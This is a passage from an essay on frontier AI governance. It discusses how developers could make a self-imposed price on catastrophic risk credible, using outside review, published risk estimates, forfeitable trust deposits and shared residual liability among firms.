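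Another reply comes from a model by Jensen and colleagues, who define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. In the model, giving extra resources to a much more cautious developer usually makes the world safer than giving them to its rivals. Giving them to one that is only somewhat more cautious often makes the world more dangerous, because the race becomes more intense. So a developer that says it must keep up for the sake of safety has to be much more cautious than its rivals, and it weakens its own argument if it relaxes its safeguards to keep up. Every developer can also believe that it is more cautious than the others.

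### What would make the price credible

A developer can drop its internal price as easily as it adopted it, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a more prominent promise. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a price if someone other than the developer estimated the risk. Anthropic's policy contains a rough version of this. The company promises an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an independent researcher would need. The trustees must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company and are free to publish their disagreements.

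The timing of the reviews is a weakness. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may already have acted by the time they finish. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finish before the board's own. A price would need this, because an estimate that arrives after the release cannot affect the charge.

Publishing the price would also help, provided that the company published its risk estimates and the decisions the price changed. Investors could learn little from ExxonMobil's published $80 about the cost in its project budgets. A developer's lawyers would probably resist publishing this information, but the developer could share it with staff instead. Anthropic's policy already requires the company to show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Staff who had seen last year's price would notice if it had since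 halved.

Money that management cannot get back would be stronger evidence that a developer will keep its price. Suppose a developer puts $2 billion in an independent trust, on the condition that it forfeits the money if it drops its price within ten years. If the price costs it $500 million a year, dropping it would save about $2 billion over five years and $3.4 billion over ten, discounted at 8%. The deposit would deter a company that looked less than five years ahead from dropping the price, but not one that expected the savings to continue for the full ten. A larger deposit would deter companies that look further ahead, though shareholders would be less likely to agree to it. Anthropic was days from listing on the stock market in mid-November, and OpenAI had postponed its listing until 2027. Their future owners may care less about the price than the founders who set it.

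The strongest support would come from several developers adopting a price at once. Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a law under which, if one developer caused a disaster and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, measured by a formula based on computing, model size and revenue. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another, and might agree on safety standards and audits. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

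Five developers worth $1 trillion each could together pay for 5% of a $100 trillion disaster, compared with 1% for one alone. The other 95% of the harm would still fall on other people. The scheme would do more through the monitoring than through the money. Like insurance, the scheme could also make each developer less careful, so Friedman suggests that the developer at fault should normally have to pay everything it has before the others contribute.

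Without a law, developers could each promise to charge themselves as long as the others did. Anthropic's second commitment already has this form, since the company promises to match its competitors' safety once it has strong evidence that they can all contain the risk. But if five developers made that promise and none could check the others, all five could keep waiting for the evidence and never charge themselves.
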